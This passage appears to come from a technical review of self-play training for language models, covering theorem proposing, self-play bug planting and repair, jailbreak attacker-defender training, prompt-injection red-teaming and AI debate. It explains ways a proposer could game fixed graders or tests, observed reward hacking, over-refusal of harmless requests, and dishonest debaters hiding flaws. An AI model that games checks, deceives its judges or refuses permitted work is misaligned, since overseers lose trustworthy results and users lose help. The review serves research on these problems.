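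The formula always has a plateau, so a good fit cannot show whether learning would stop there. Some false statements may also have passed the filters, so a plateau of 67.1% does not mean that the model failed on a third of the provable theorems.

### Could the proposer learn to fool the guide?

The guide received more outside help than the name "self-guided" suggests. Bailey and colleagues ran a long test, read the proposer's statements, and wrote instructions telling the guide to give lower scores for the flaws they found. They also fine-tuned it on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini, because the original model gave its scores in a usable format only 55% of the time. A new subject might require repeating this work.

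The guide stays fixed after that, while the proposer keeps learning what the guide rewards. The proposer's average guide score remained high throughout training, but it would also be high if the proposer had found a loophole. The formula has at least one potential loophole, because it adds relevance to the other ratings instead of multiplying by it. A statement unrelated to the target has a relevance of 1, so it gets a guide score of 4 if it has a simple conclusion and no redundant premises. If the solver proves it once in eight attempts, the reward is 3.5, the same as for the clear and relevant inequality in the example above. The results don't show that the proposer exploited this, and seeing the target probably steers it towards related statements.

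Other systems show how a learner can exploit a fixed score. In *SCOPE* (2026), a fixed copy of the starting model grades written answers, and without a length limit the answers kept getting longer because the copy tended to give long ones higher grades. The risk in SGS is smaller because Lean still checks every proof. A proposer that exploited the guide's scoring would make the solver spend time on useless statements, but could not get the solver rewarded for wrong proofs.

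Replacing the guide with a calculation does not remove the problem. *CompassPlay* (2026) uses the same 3,323 theorems but gives the proposer solved theorems as starting points. The reward for a new statement is higher if training on its proof would change the solver's weights in a similar direction to training on the original theorem's proof. Copying the original is the easiest way to get a high reward, and after 75 rounds 96% of the eligible statements were near copies. Multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the wording differed from the original reduced this to below 0.5%. After 150 rounds, the solver had solved 2,031 targets with this reward and 2,010 with a reward based on difficulty alone, but each reward was tested in only one run.

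Bailey and colleagues expect that a fixed guide will not be enough for the hardest problems, because the kinds of statements that help will change as the solver improves. They suggest training the guide to give high scores to statements that soon led to a solution of their target. This would tie the guide's scores to the solver's progress but provide little feedback on targets that remain unsolved.

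## Self-play SWE-RL: one agent plants bugs and repairs them

Absolute Zero's coding problems are short functions, and a theorem in Lean often takes only a few lines. Most software work happens in repositories, which hold a project's source files, tests and history of changes. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applies self-play to real repositories. Its method, Self-play SWE-RL (SSR), trains one model to plant bugs as the proposer and repair them as the solver. In both roles the model is an agent that runs commands and edits files over many steps before submitting anything.

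Training tasks for such agents usually come from people, who report problems and write tests for the repairs. SSR needs only a copy of each repository with its dependencies installed. The model must find the tests itself and work out how to run them.

### Planting a bug

The proposer first explores the repository, chooses a set of passing tests and writes a script to run them. It then damages the code. Depending on the prompt, it either deletes whole files or chunks of code, or searches the project's history for old bug fixes and improvements and undoes some of them. In both cases the project must still run, so that the bug is an error in behaviour rather than syntax.

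Next, the proposer hides the bug by deleting or weakening some of the tests that now fail, because real bugs often survive in code that no test covers. In an example from Prophet, a forecasting library, one test fitted a model starting from an earlier model's parameters. The weakened test leaves out those parameters, so it no longer checks that feature.

The proposer submits five files, which together make up the bug artifact:

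| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| Test script | Commands that run the chosen tests |
| List of test files | The files to restore to their original versions before scoring |
| Test parser | A program that turns the tests' output into a list of passes and failures |
| Bug patch | The changes that put the bug into the code |
| Test-weakening patch | The changes that hide the bug from the tests |

A patch lists the lines to add and remove, so it can be applied in reverse. The reversed test-weakening patch shows what the repaired code must do, so the solver receives it as the task description.

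### Checking that the bug is real

SSR runs the five files through a series of checks before the solver sees the bug:

- The listed test files exist in the original repository and include every file that the weakening patch changes.
- The parser reads the test output correctly.
- Enough tests pass on the original code.
- The bug patch changes a minimum number of files and makes a minimum number of passing tests fail.
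- Some of the failing tests pass again once the weakening patch is applied.
- Every file in the bug patch contributes to the bug.

Wei and colleagues call the last check inverse mutation testing. Ordinary mutation testing plants small faults in a program to find out whether its tests catch them. SSR starts from the fully broken code, restores each changed file on its own and runs the original tests. Suppose a bug changes three files and makes five tests fail. If restoring the first file makes two of those tests pass and restoring the second makes one pass, but restoring the third makes none pass, SSR rejects the bug.

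This check stops the proposer from padding a bug with irrelevant changes. It also excludes some genuine bugs, such as those where every failing test needs two files repaired together, because restoring either file alone doesn't make any of those tests pass.

### Repairing it

The solver receives the broken code with the weakened tests. SSR first deletes the repository's history so that the solver can't look up the original code. Instead of a written bug report, the solver gets the reversed patch and an instruction to make the code pass. Wei and colleagues tried having the model write reports, but these copied the tests, made little sense and converged on the same patterns.

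When the solver submits a repair, SSR restores the original test files, so tampering with them has no effect. The solver receives a reward of +1 if all the relevant tests pass and −1 otherwise. Because the solver has seen the tests, it could write code that passes them without restoring the general behaviour. Wei and colleagues did not observe this, but suggest keeping some tests hidden in future.

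SSR creates higher-order bugs by applying a failed repair on top of the original bug, and the solver starts afresh from the resulting code. These bugs resemble the mistakes developers make while writing code, whereas a deletion leaves a gap that the solver has to fill from scratch. SSR stops after one step because bugs built from further failures would probably overlap with existing ones.

### Rewarding the proposer

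The solver typically makes eight attempts at each bug. With s as the solve rate, the proposer's reward is:

- −1 if the bug fails any check
- −0.8 if s is 0 or 1
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise

| Successful repairs in 8 attempts | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.8 |
| 1 | 0.775 |
| 2 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.1 |
| 6 | −0.35 |
| 8 | −0.8 |

For valid bugs, this reward is Absolute Zero's multiplied by 1.8, minus 0.8, so it ranks them in the same order, and the average reward again peaks when the solver's true chance of success is about 26%. The difference is that a valid but useless bug earns only 0.2 more than an invalid one, compared with a full point more in Absolute Zero.

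When Wei and colleagues replaced the feedback on difficulty with a reward of +1 for any valid bug and −1 for any invalid one, the results were almost as good. They suggest that a single noisy number gives the proposer too little information about what makes a bug hard. For example, if the solver has an even chance of repairing a bug on each attempt, the expected four successes would earn the proposer 0.1, but 29% of the time chance alone will move the reward to 0.55 or above, or to −0.35 or below.

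### Gains over human data

Wei and colleagues started with an early version of Code World Model (CWM), a 32-billion-parameter model from Meta, saved before its reinforcement learning stage. They trained it for 150 steps on 512 GPUs, then tested it on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real software issues checked by people, and on the 731 public problems of SWE-Bench Pro, which are more complex. SSR raised the score by 10.4 percentage points on Verified and 7.8 on Pro. Both benchmarks describe problems in ordinary language. The solver never saw such descriptions during self-play, so its skill carried over to a different kind of instruction.

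The baseline was the same model trained on the same repositories, but with human issue descriptions and tests. SSR scored higher than this baseline on both benchmarks throughout training. The standard error on SWE-bench Verified is about 2 points, so a small lead at one checkpoint would be weak evidence. A lead throughout training is stronger evidence, though checkpoints of the same model are not independent tests.

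Simply telling the proposer to introduce bugs worked worst, because it settled on one-line changes such as replacing a 0 with a 1. Deleting code worked better, and mixing deletions with reversals of past code changes worked best.

Wei and colleagues also trained a model only to repair bugs, using valid, solvable bugs from early self-play runs. This model did worse than one trained with full self-play, which they attribute to the lack of new bugs. But it also got no practice planting bugs, which involves finding tests, running them and understanding what they cover, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Training only on planting bugs made the model worse at repairing them.

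With longer training, the process became unstable and the model's output degenerated into gibberish. Wei and colleagues could not establish the cause, but they list self-play itself as one possibility.

### Absolute scores and later agents

Two other groups have since run SSR as a baseline for methods of their own, with smaller gains. Xiao, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Socratic-SWE*, used a model with 9 billion parameters, and Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-growth*, used one with 30 billion:

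| Starting model | Benchmark | Before | After SSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | SWE-bench Verified | 42.6% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | SWE-Bench Pro | 17.2% | 20.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | SWE-Bench Pro | 27.7% | 29.1% |

Both groups had more reason to tune their own methods than to tune the baseline, and the gain in the last row is about as large as the variation between repeated evaluations. Still, SSR did better than the other self-play methods that Xiao and colleagues adapted to repositories. Absolute Zero and SPIRAL peaked after two rounds, and R-Zero ended below its starting score. SSR was still improving after three rounds, but had nearly levelled off by the fifth, at 48.0% on SWE-bench Verified.

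Liang and colleagues investigated why self-play taught their model so little. They had it attempt 63 planted bugs four times each. It failed every attempt at 47 of them and succeeded every time at 3, so 79% of the bugs gave no learning signal. A stronger model repaired 17 of the 47 at least once, so many of these bugs were solvable. SWE-growth trains the weaker model on such repairs, then returns to reinforcement learning on bugs the model sometimes solves. This raised the model's SWE-Bench Pro score to 31.7%.

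Other kinds of training have produced higher scores. *CWM* (2025) reports that the released CWM, after its own reinforcement learning stage, scored 53.9% on SWE-bench Verified. By April 2026, *SWE-TRACE* (2026) had reported 63.5% for a model with 30 billion parameters, trained with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. For SWE-Bench Pro, the unofficial tracker CodeSOTA lists results from 55% to 67% on an undated page, *SWE-Bench-Pro*. These include 58% for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since superseded.

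Scores from different papers are only roughly comparable, because they also depend on the software that connects a model to the repository. CWM's score drops from 53.9% to 37.6% with a simpler set of tools.

### How the proposer could win without teaching anything

More self-play brings a chess program closer to perfect play, as its designers want, but perfect play by SSR's proposer would defeat the purpose of training. Wei and colleagues show in an appendix that the proposer could earn its best possible reward while the solver learned nothing.

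The simplest trick is a test that passes at random. If it passes 26% of the time whatever the code does, the solve rate stays near the proposer's ideal forever. A rule against randomness would not be enough, because the test could decide the result from a hash of the submitted code's text. The same code would then always get the same result, but different repairs would get unrelated ones. The test could also recognise the original code and let it pass.

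SSR blocks the direct version of this trick, because the tests must already exist in the repository and SSR restores them before scoring. But the proposer still writes the script that runs the tests and the parser that reports the results, and it could in principle hide the same trick in either.

The proposer could also put the random failure into the program itself and scramble the rest of the code until the solver cannot find it. The solver's best response would then be to change nothing and hope the tests pass by chance. Inverse mutation testing makes this harder because if the proposer scrambles a file that still works, restoring that file repairs no test, and SSR should reject the bug.

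No such check stops a proposer from becoming too narrow. Wei and colleagues give the example of long multiplication, where a proposer can keep problems at the right difficulty just by adding digits. In software, it could hide the same type of bug under increasingly confusing code, or chain several moderately hard bugs together. These bugs would all be valid, and the solve rate would look ideal.

Wei and colleagues therefore recommend against letting the proposer fully optimise its reward. They suggest that it stay close to its original instructions and draw on a large and varied collection of real code, which also supplies knowledge that a closed loop lacks. They did not see the extreme strategies in training. The weak effect of the solve-rate reward may have helped prevent them, since a proposer that learns little from its reward is unlikely to discover how to exploit it.

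### Drift away from realistic bugs

A proposer can go wrong without any clever strategy. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) let the proposer make any edit to a correct Python function. Tests checked whether the edit broke the function and whether the repair worked. The proposer received the highest reward for bugs that the solver repaired in some but not all of four attempts.

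To find out whether the practice helped with realistic bugs, Choi and colleagues built a benchmark called BugSourceBench. It contains the same tasks with bugs from four sources:

- mistakes that people planted in correct solutions
- faulty programs that a language model wrote and people then edited
- mistakes made by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B in ordinary coding
- mistakes made by gpt-oss-20b in ordinary coding

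Self-play improved both roles as intended. The proposer's bugs became harder for a fixed solver to repair, and the solver became better at repairing bugs from a fixed proposer. But on BugSourceBench, the repair rate rose early in training and then fell, with the largest drop on the two sources that involved people. Tests can show that an edit breaks a program, but they can't show whether a person would make that mistake.

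The remedy, Anchored Self-Play, uses 900 reference bugs from the same four sources, taken from separate tasks. Some of them replace planted bugs in the solver's training. The proposer also earns a bonus for edits that resemble the reference bugs more than its recent edits did, as measured by a second model that compares pieces of code. These are the repair rates on 127 tasks:

| | Human | Human-edited | Qwen-7B | gpt-oss-20b | Average |
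|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 63.7% | 31.5% | 8.7% | 12.6% | 29.1% |
| Anchored Self-Play | 65.0% | 37.0% | 21.3% | 21.3% | 36.1% |

The starting model averaged 25.8%, so plain self-play still scored higher than no training. Choi and colleagues chose which version of each model to test using separate validation tasks, and this would favour versions from before the worst of the decline.

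Anchoring helped least on purely human bugs, where drift had supposedly done the most damage. Its advantage there is 1.3 points, or about two tasks, and most of the gain comes from bugs written by models. Adding reference bugs to plain self-play without the bonus raised the average only to 29.5%, while the bonus alone gave 30.9%, so seeing reference bugs in training does not explain the gain. As few as 50 reference bugs were enough for some improvement.

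These experiments cover single functions and place no limits on the kind of edit. SSR's prompts restrict its proposer to deleting code and undoing real changes, so it has less room to drift. This may partly explain why historical changes gave the best results.

### SPADE: writing the whole environment

In SPADE, by Liu and colleagues, the proposer writes complete environments as Python programs, including the rules and the scoring. One function sets up the task, and another takes the solver's action and returns the new situation with any reward. An environment might be a deduction game that lasts several turns, or a simulated database with tools for changing it and a series of user requests.

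With so much freedom, the proposer depends heavily on outside material for variety. SPADE gives it documents such as mathematics web pages, science textbooks and code. On a measure where 1 means all the environments are completely different, SPADE scored 0.68 with these documents and 0.04 without them. A version that kept the documents but did not train the proposer or give it a memory of earlier environments scored 0.70, so the variety came from the documents and not from self-play. Training and memory helped with difficulty instead, and late in the run the solver won between 20% and 80% of its attempts in about a third of the environments.

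A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters raised its average score on eight mathematics, science, coding and puzzle benchmarks from 50.2 to 58.3, compared with 53.0 when it trained on the better of two fixed collections of environments. Scores rose by 6 to 18 points on the puzzles, which are closest to the training games, and by about one point on competition mathematics. In a separate run with tool-use environments, the model's score on ACEBench-Agent, a test of multi-step tool use, rose from 62.0 to 75.9.

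SPADE's hints are meant to keep the proposer from being rewarded for useless environments, but in practice they determine only 40% of its reward. The other 60% depends on the solver's win rate and is highest when that rate is between 40% and 60%. A game decided by a coin toss would earn that part in full, even though the hint would not help the solver. Checking that a game's code is well formed and runs would not catch this problem. For tool-use environments, Liu and colleagues also test every success condition under several random seeds and have a language model check that the available tools can satisfy it.

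## Attacker and defender: self-play for safety training

Developers usually train chatbots to refuse harmful requests using a fixed set of examples. A chatbot can learn to refuse those and still comply with a disguised request, called a jailbreak. Researchers therefore train a second model, the attacker, to write new jailbreaks. But an attacker trained against a fixed chatbot tends to repeat one tactic that works. If the two train together, the chatbot, or defender, learns to resist that tactic and the attacker has to look for another.

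*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Self-RedTeam, a method in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The name comes from red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

### Scoring harm and refusal

Each round starts from a seed request, and half of the seeds are harmful. The model first plays the attacker and rewrites the seed. It tries to make a harmful request look less suspicious without changing its purpose, or a harmless request look dangerous while keeping it harmless. The model then plays the defender and answers the rewritten request. It reasons privately before writing in each role, and neither role sees the other's reasoning.

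A separate classifier, WildGuard, judges whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. The defender gains points for a response that does no harm and loses them for a harmful one. It also gains points for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and loses them for doing the opposite. The attacker's score is the defender's with the sign reversed. If each part is worth one point, the scores are:

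| Request | Response | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Safe response, not a refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Safe answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | 0 | 0 |

Without harmless seeds, the defender could always get the top score by refusing every request. The attacker also earns a bonus if its rewritten request stays as the seed was, whether harmful or harmless, and both roles earn a bonus for following the required format.

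### What the equilibrium result guarantees

Liu and colleagues prove a theorem about a simplified version of this game. A harmful response earns the defender −1, a refusal earns 0, and any other safe response earns between 0 and 1. The theorem states that at a Nash equilibrium the defender responds safely to every possible request. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the equilibrium defender gives a harmful response to some request.
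2. An attacker could make that request every time, which would leave the defender with −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender earns −1.
3. The defender could earn at least 0 by refusing everything. It would gain by switching, so this is not an equilibrium.

"Safe" here means safe according to the judge. The proof also assumes that each request always gets the same response, but language models sample their responses. For them, the argument shows only that the average reward on each request is at least 0. The defender could still respond harmfully up to half the time to requests the equilibrium attacker never makes, if its other responses earned the full reward. The proof also fails with the scores in the table, because a harmful answer to a harmless request earns the same as a needless refusal. To avoid this, the harm part of the reward has to be worth more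 than the refusal part.

Liu and colleagues say that the theorem describes an equilibrium and does not guarantee that training will reach one. It implies very little about a defender before equilibrium, because the second step relies on an attacker that has already found the defender's worst weakness. A defender that beats a weaker attacker may still be vulnerable to requests that attacker hasn't found. During training, nearly all of the defender's responses to its own attacker were harmless, yet one of the finished models gave harmful responses to 37% of the jailbreaks in a benchmark. Measuring how far a model is from equilibrium would require finding the most damaging request, which is the problem the training was meant to solve.

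### Self-play compared with training only the defender

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which had already received ordinary safety training. The harmless requests are written to look like jailbreaks. AlpacaEval 2 measures the quality of answers, and IFEval measures how well a model follows precise instructions.

| | WildJailbreak: attacks that succeed | HarmBench: attacks that succeed | Harmless requests answered | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval |
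|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 74.2% | 13.1% | 99.2% | 36.9 | 80.4 |
| Defender only | 51.4% | 8.3% | 98.3% | 22.5 | 68.5 |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.6% | 95.5% | 21.0 | 69.1 |
| Defender only, with ordinary examples | 50.5% | 8.4% | 98.8% | 35.5 | 74.6 |
| Self-play, with ordinary examples | 37.2% | 6.4% | 96.9% | 38.1 | 74.3 |

Self-play made the model safer than training only the defender did, but both methods lowered the quality of its ordinary answers. Liu and colleagues therefore added 30,000 of the original model's answers to the training data. This restored the AlpacaEval score but reduced the safety gain, and instruction-following remained below its starting level. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, hardly changed.

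Self-play's advantage over defender-only training was less consistent on other models. With ordinary examples, self-play reduced the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on Llama-3.1-8B from 25.9% to 21.4%, but it did slightly worse on HarmBench (14.4% compared with 13.7%).

The comparison also does not show whether the attacker needs to learn, because the defender-only model trained only on the original seed requests, not on rewritten ones. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, using a related game called AdvGame. Before training, 69.6% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B. Training with an attacker that learned only the required format reduced this to 16.6%, and training with an attacker that kept improving reduced it to 8.5%. Most of the benefit therefore came from practising on rewritten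 requests, though a learning attacker roughly halved the remaining failures.

### Do the attacks stay varied?

Liu and colleagues also trained an attacker against a fixed defender. They had GPT-4o sort about 250 attacks from each method into 35 known tactics:

| | Self-play | Attacker only |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks using the most common tactic | 29.8% | 86.3% |
| Effective number of tactics | 4.6 | 1.9 |

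The effective number is 2 to the power of the entropy in bits, so attacks spread evenly over four tactics would score 4. The attacker trained alone also did not always follow its instructions, and only about 60% of its rewritten requests matched the seed in whether they were harmful.

Liu and colleagues report that the untrained model assigned much lower probability to the trained attacker's requests than to its own, and they present this as evidence that self-play finds new attacks. The evidence is weak, because a model rarely assigns low probability to its own writing.

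*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) reports that training the attacker and defender together with GRPO tends to make attacks less varied, which may leave the defender open to unfamiliar ones. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI also found that the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks in preliminary runs with a single defender. Training it against many defenders with different strengths helped, because it had to find each one's weaknesses.

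### Dropping the zero-sum form

Paulus and colleagues object to zero-sum games, in which the attacker's reward is the exact opposite of the defender's. In such a game, the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is a bad response to both harmless and harmful requests. They argue that this makes the attacker's task too easy, and that the resulting defender will not be robust. In AdvGame, the attacker has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other, so it wins if the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one, but not if the defender produces gibberish.

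Self-RedTeam's scoring has a different weakness, which is that WildGuard checks only for harm and refusal. Gibberish in reply to a harmless request would probably count as a safe answer and get the full score. This may be one reason answer quality fell so far without the ordinary examples.

AdvGame also gives the attacker and defender separate weights. Paulus and colleagues argue that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted is unsafe as a defender, and that shared weights can lead the attacker to refuse its task. In Self-RedTeam, which uses shared weights, the Llama-3.1-8B attacker refused 25% of the time, although the Qwen attackers almost never did. Liu and colleagues chose shared weights to save memory and so that training would expose the model's own weaknesses.

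A further change is that AdvGame's judge compares two responses instead of scoring each one. Paulus and colleagues also ran a version with separate scores, trained with GRPO. These are their results for Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o judging the attacks:

| | HarmBench: attacks that succeed | WildJailbreak: attacks that succeed | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 31.6% | 69.6% | 100% |
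| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 98.4% |
| AdvGame, separate scores | 14.9% | 22.3% | 93.6% |
| AdvGame, pairwise comparisons | 4.7% | 8.5% | 94.4% |

Both versions of AdvGame drop the zero-sum form and the shared weights, so neither change explains the large difference between the two versions' results. The pairwise version also generates its training text with a running average of recent weights. Without that average, 49.5% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded, a higher rate than against Self-RedTeam. The results favour AdvGame as a whole, but none of these comparisons isolates the effect of dropping the zero-sum form.

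*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) keeps opposing rewards, and argues that they stabilise training and rule out degenerate solutions in which both players' scores improve together. GPT-Red's rewards are usually asymmetric, because the defender must both resist the attack and complete its original task. If the defender ignores the attack but fails at the task, neither player earns a reward.

### The cost in needless refusals

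Self-RedTeam's experiments on Llama-3.1-8B show how closely safety and refusal are linked:

| | WildJailbreak: attacks that succeed | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 67.5% | 98.4% |
| Self-play without private reasoning | 2.4% | 52.8% |
| Self-play | 14.0% | 85.2% |
| Self-play, with ordinary examples | 21.4% | 93.6% |

The safest version refused almost half of the harmless requests, and each change that made the model answer more of them also made more attacks succeed. The problem depends on the model, since Qwen2.5-14B still answered 94.8% of the harmless requests when trained without private reasoning.

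When Paulus and colleagues trained Llama with Self-RedTeam's public code, it answered only 72.8% of the harmless requests, and its AlpacaEval score fell from 29.9 to 13.1. Llama trained with their own method, AdvGame, answered 69.9% but kept the quality of its ordinary answers. The researchers suggest that the Llama attacker was too weak to write the hardest harmless requests, so the defender wasn't trained on them. On XSTest, where harmless requests contain alarming words, the same AdvGame model answered 88.0%, up from 84.4% before training, so a single refusal benchmark can be misleading.

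Using equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, as *MAGIC* (2026) also does, encourages the defender to answer harmless ones, but developers must still decide how much safety to trade for helpfulness. In Paulus and colleagues' comparison, the model with the lowest success rate for WildJailbreak attacks (0.1%) answered only 11.2% of the harmless requests.

### Dependence on the harm classifier

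The classifier's mistakes affect training. If WildGuard labels a disguised harmful request as harmless, the defender loses points for refusing it. The attacker loses its bonus for staying faithful to the seed, but the penalty still trains the defender to comply with harmful requests.

Liu and colleagues offer evidence that their gains hold when the judge used in testing differs from the classifier that supplied the training rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with rewards from Qwen3Guard and tested it with WildGuard. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 44.1% of the time, compared with 48.9% when WildGuard had also supplied the rewards. They also used other judges to test the models against automated attackers that adapt to the models' responses. PAIR, which refines one request repeatedly, succeeded against the 14-billion-parameter model 10.8% of the time, down from 21.8%. X-Teaming, which spreads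 an attack over several turns, still succeeded for 66% of the 50 harmful behaviours tested, down from 76%.

Paulus and colleagues confirmed some of these gains in their tests, but not all. Liu and colleagues report that the success rate of attacks on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 39.0% to 22.2% on DAN, a collection of jailbreaks that tell a model to ignore its rules. Paulus and colleagues, using GPT-4o as the judge, measured 36.3% both before and after training.

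In AdvGame, the rewards recorded during training looked better when the judge scored responses separately instead of comparing them in pairs. But 30.8% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against the resulting model, compared with 8.5% against the model trained with pairwise comparisons. Paulus and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking.

### GPT-Red at production scale

GPT-Red mainly writes prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material such as emails or web pages to make an AI agent act against its user's wishes. Success is often easier to check for an injection than for a conversation about a harmful topic. In some tasks, a program checks whether the defender revealed a code it was told to keep secret. For jailbreaks, GPT-Red's training still relies on a judge with a scoring guide.

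Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, using about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that, in a replica of a public red-teaming competition, the model found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human participants. Some of this advantage comes from testing and revising attacks. Without the extra training, GPT-5.5 roughly matched people when it wrote a single attack and did much better when it could try attacks on the defender first.

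OpenAI does not deploy GPT-Red, but used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 therefore learned from a finished attacker rather than taking part in the self-play. OpenAI reports that the model's general abilities were unaffected and that it did not become safer simply by refusing more. GPT-5.6 failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which arrive in the user's own message. It did worse against unfamiliar indirect attacks. When Wallace and colleagues withheld GPT-Red's strongest attacks and some whole types of task from training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks, depending on the test. They describe robustness as "far from solved".

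## The debate proposal and its theory

Training against a judge can reward good answers only if the judge can recognise them. A classifier can often detect a harmful reply, but nobody can check a proof thousands of pages long without help. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei of OpenAI proposed debate as a way round this limit. Two copies of a model argue in front of a weaker judge, and the winner receives the reward.

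### The rules and the hope behind them

A debate has four steps:

1. Both debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. The judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.
4. The verdict sets the rewards, which are zero-sum.

Self-play trains the model in both seats. After training, the model can simply answer questions without a debate.

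The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the best strategy, and self-play that reaches an equilibrium should produce honest debaters. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as a hypothesis to test separately for each kind of question and judge.

In the proposal's example, two debaters recommend holiday destinations. One suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali, which is warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If the debate ended at the passport objection, the judge might choose Alaska, so it continues until one side has no reply that it expects to change the judge's mind. A debater that switches to Hawaii loses because it has abandoned its first answer. This rule keeps debates short, since they follow a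 single line of argument instead of covering every point about every destination.

### Narrowing a calculation to one step

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are from 1 to 64. The right answer is 18, but the generator, the debater defending an answer, claims 19. It must split the range in half and give a count for each half. The critic picks the half that it disputes, the generator splits that half, and so on:

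| Range in dispute | Generator's count | Generator's split | True split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 11 + 8 | 11 + 7 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 4 + 4 | 4 + 3 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 1 + 3 | 1 + 2 |
| 57–64 | 3 | 2 + 1 | 1 + 1 |
| 57–60 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 0 + 1 |
| 57–58 | 1 | 57 is prime, 58 is not | neither is prime |

The judge checks that each split adds up, then checks whether 57 is prime. Since 57 is 3 × 19, the critic wins. Two true counts can't add up to a false total, so the generator has to make a new false claim in every round. Doubling the range adds only one round, so 100 rounds are enough for all the numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, far too many to check one by one.

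The same method works for a simulation in which each step follows exactly from the one before. The generator states the result after all the steps and after half of them, the critic says which half contains an error, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about a single step.

### From NP to PSPACE

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they require, to work out how far debate could extend a judge's reach. They replace the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. What H can decide about a question q depends on how much argument it hears:

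- With no argument, H can decide the problems in P, which it can solve by itself.
- With one argument x, it can decide the problems in NP, where every "yes" answer has a proof that H can check. The answer is yes if there is an x for which H accepts q and x.
- With a reply y from the critic, the answer is yes if there is an x such that, for every y, H accepts q, x and y.
- With a number of rounds that grows polynomially with the question's length, H can decide every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

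The proof relies on a standard theorem that every problem in PSPACE has an equivalent formula of this alternating kind. The generator chooses a value at each "there is", and the critic chooses one at each "for every". If the formula is true, the generator can make H accept whatever the critic does, and if it is false, the critic can make H reject whatever the generator does. PSPACE includes all of NP, as well as counting primes and playing perfect Go with a limit on the number of moves.

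The result assumes that both debaters play optimally, however much computation this takes, and that the judge rules correctly on the last step. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. They also worry that people may reject a sound argument because it contradicts what they already believe. They suggest using several judges or training people to judge better.

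If the assumptions hold, the judge needs to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any problem that debate can decide efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. The generator writes out a calculation in full, and the critic points to one faulty step. If the calculation is a circuit of a million logic gates, the judge reads about 23 bits, 20 to identify the gate the critic chose and three for its output and two inputs.

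### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that received only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it classified 59.4% of the digits correctly.

In each debate, two players saw the whole image. The honest player argued for the true digit and the dishonest player for a false one. Both named their digit in advance, then took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images, even though winning an image required defeating all nine false digits. When the dishonest player did not have to commit to a digit, the honest player's win rate fell to 74.4%.

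The players were search programs with full access to the judge. The experiment therefore shows that this game favours honesty under strong play, but not that training would produce such play. The honest player also had an advantage it would not have in a verbal debate, because players could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe tests with human debaters and judges, including debates about physics problems. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

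Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test proves it is not prime without revealing its factors. Suppose the generator claims it is prime anyway and splits the claim into two parts, that the number has no prime factor below some value X and that it has none above X. The test shows that at least one part is false, but the critic would have to factor the number to identify which, and no published method can do this in a reasonable time.

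The critic in the prime-counting debate won because it knew the right count for every range. Without that knowledge, it could only guess which part of a claim was false. If every false claim splits into ten parts, one of them false, six rounds of guessing will find the flaw in one debate out of a million.

The judge can't solve this by ruling against every long argument that the critic challenges, because honest arguments can look the same. A correct argument may have hundreds of steps that all have to hold, and a dishonest critic can insist that one of them is wrong without saying which. Checking individual steps is unlikely to help the judge tell an honest argument from a dishonest one, because almost every step in the dishonest argument is also right.

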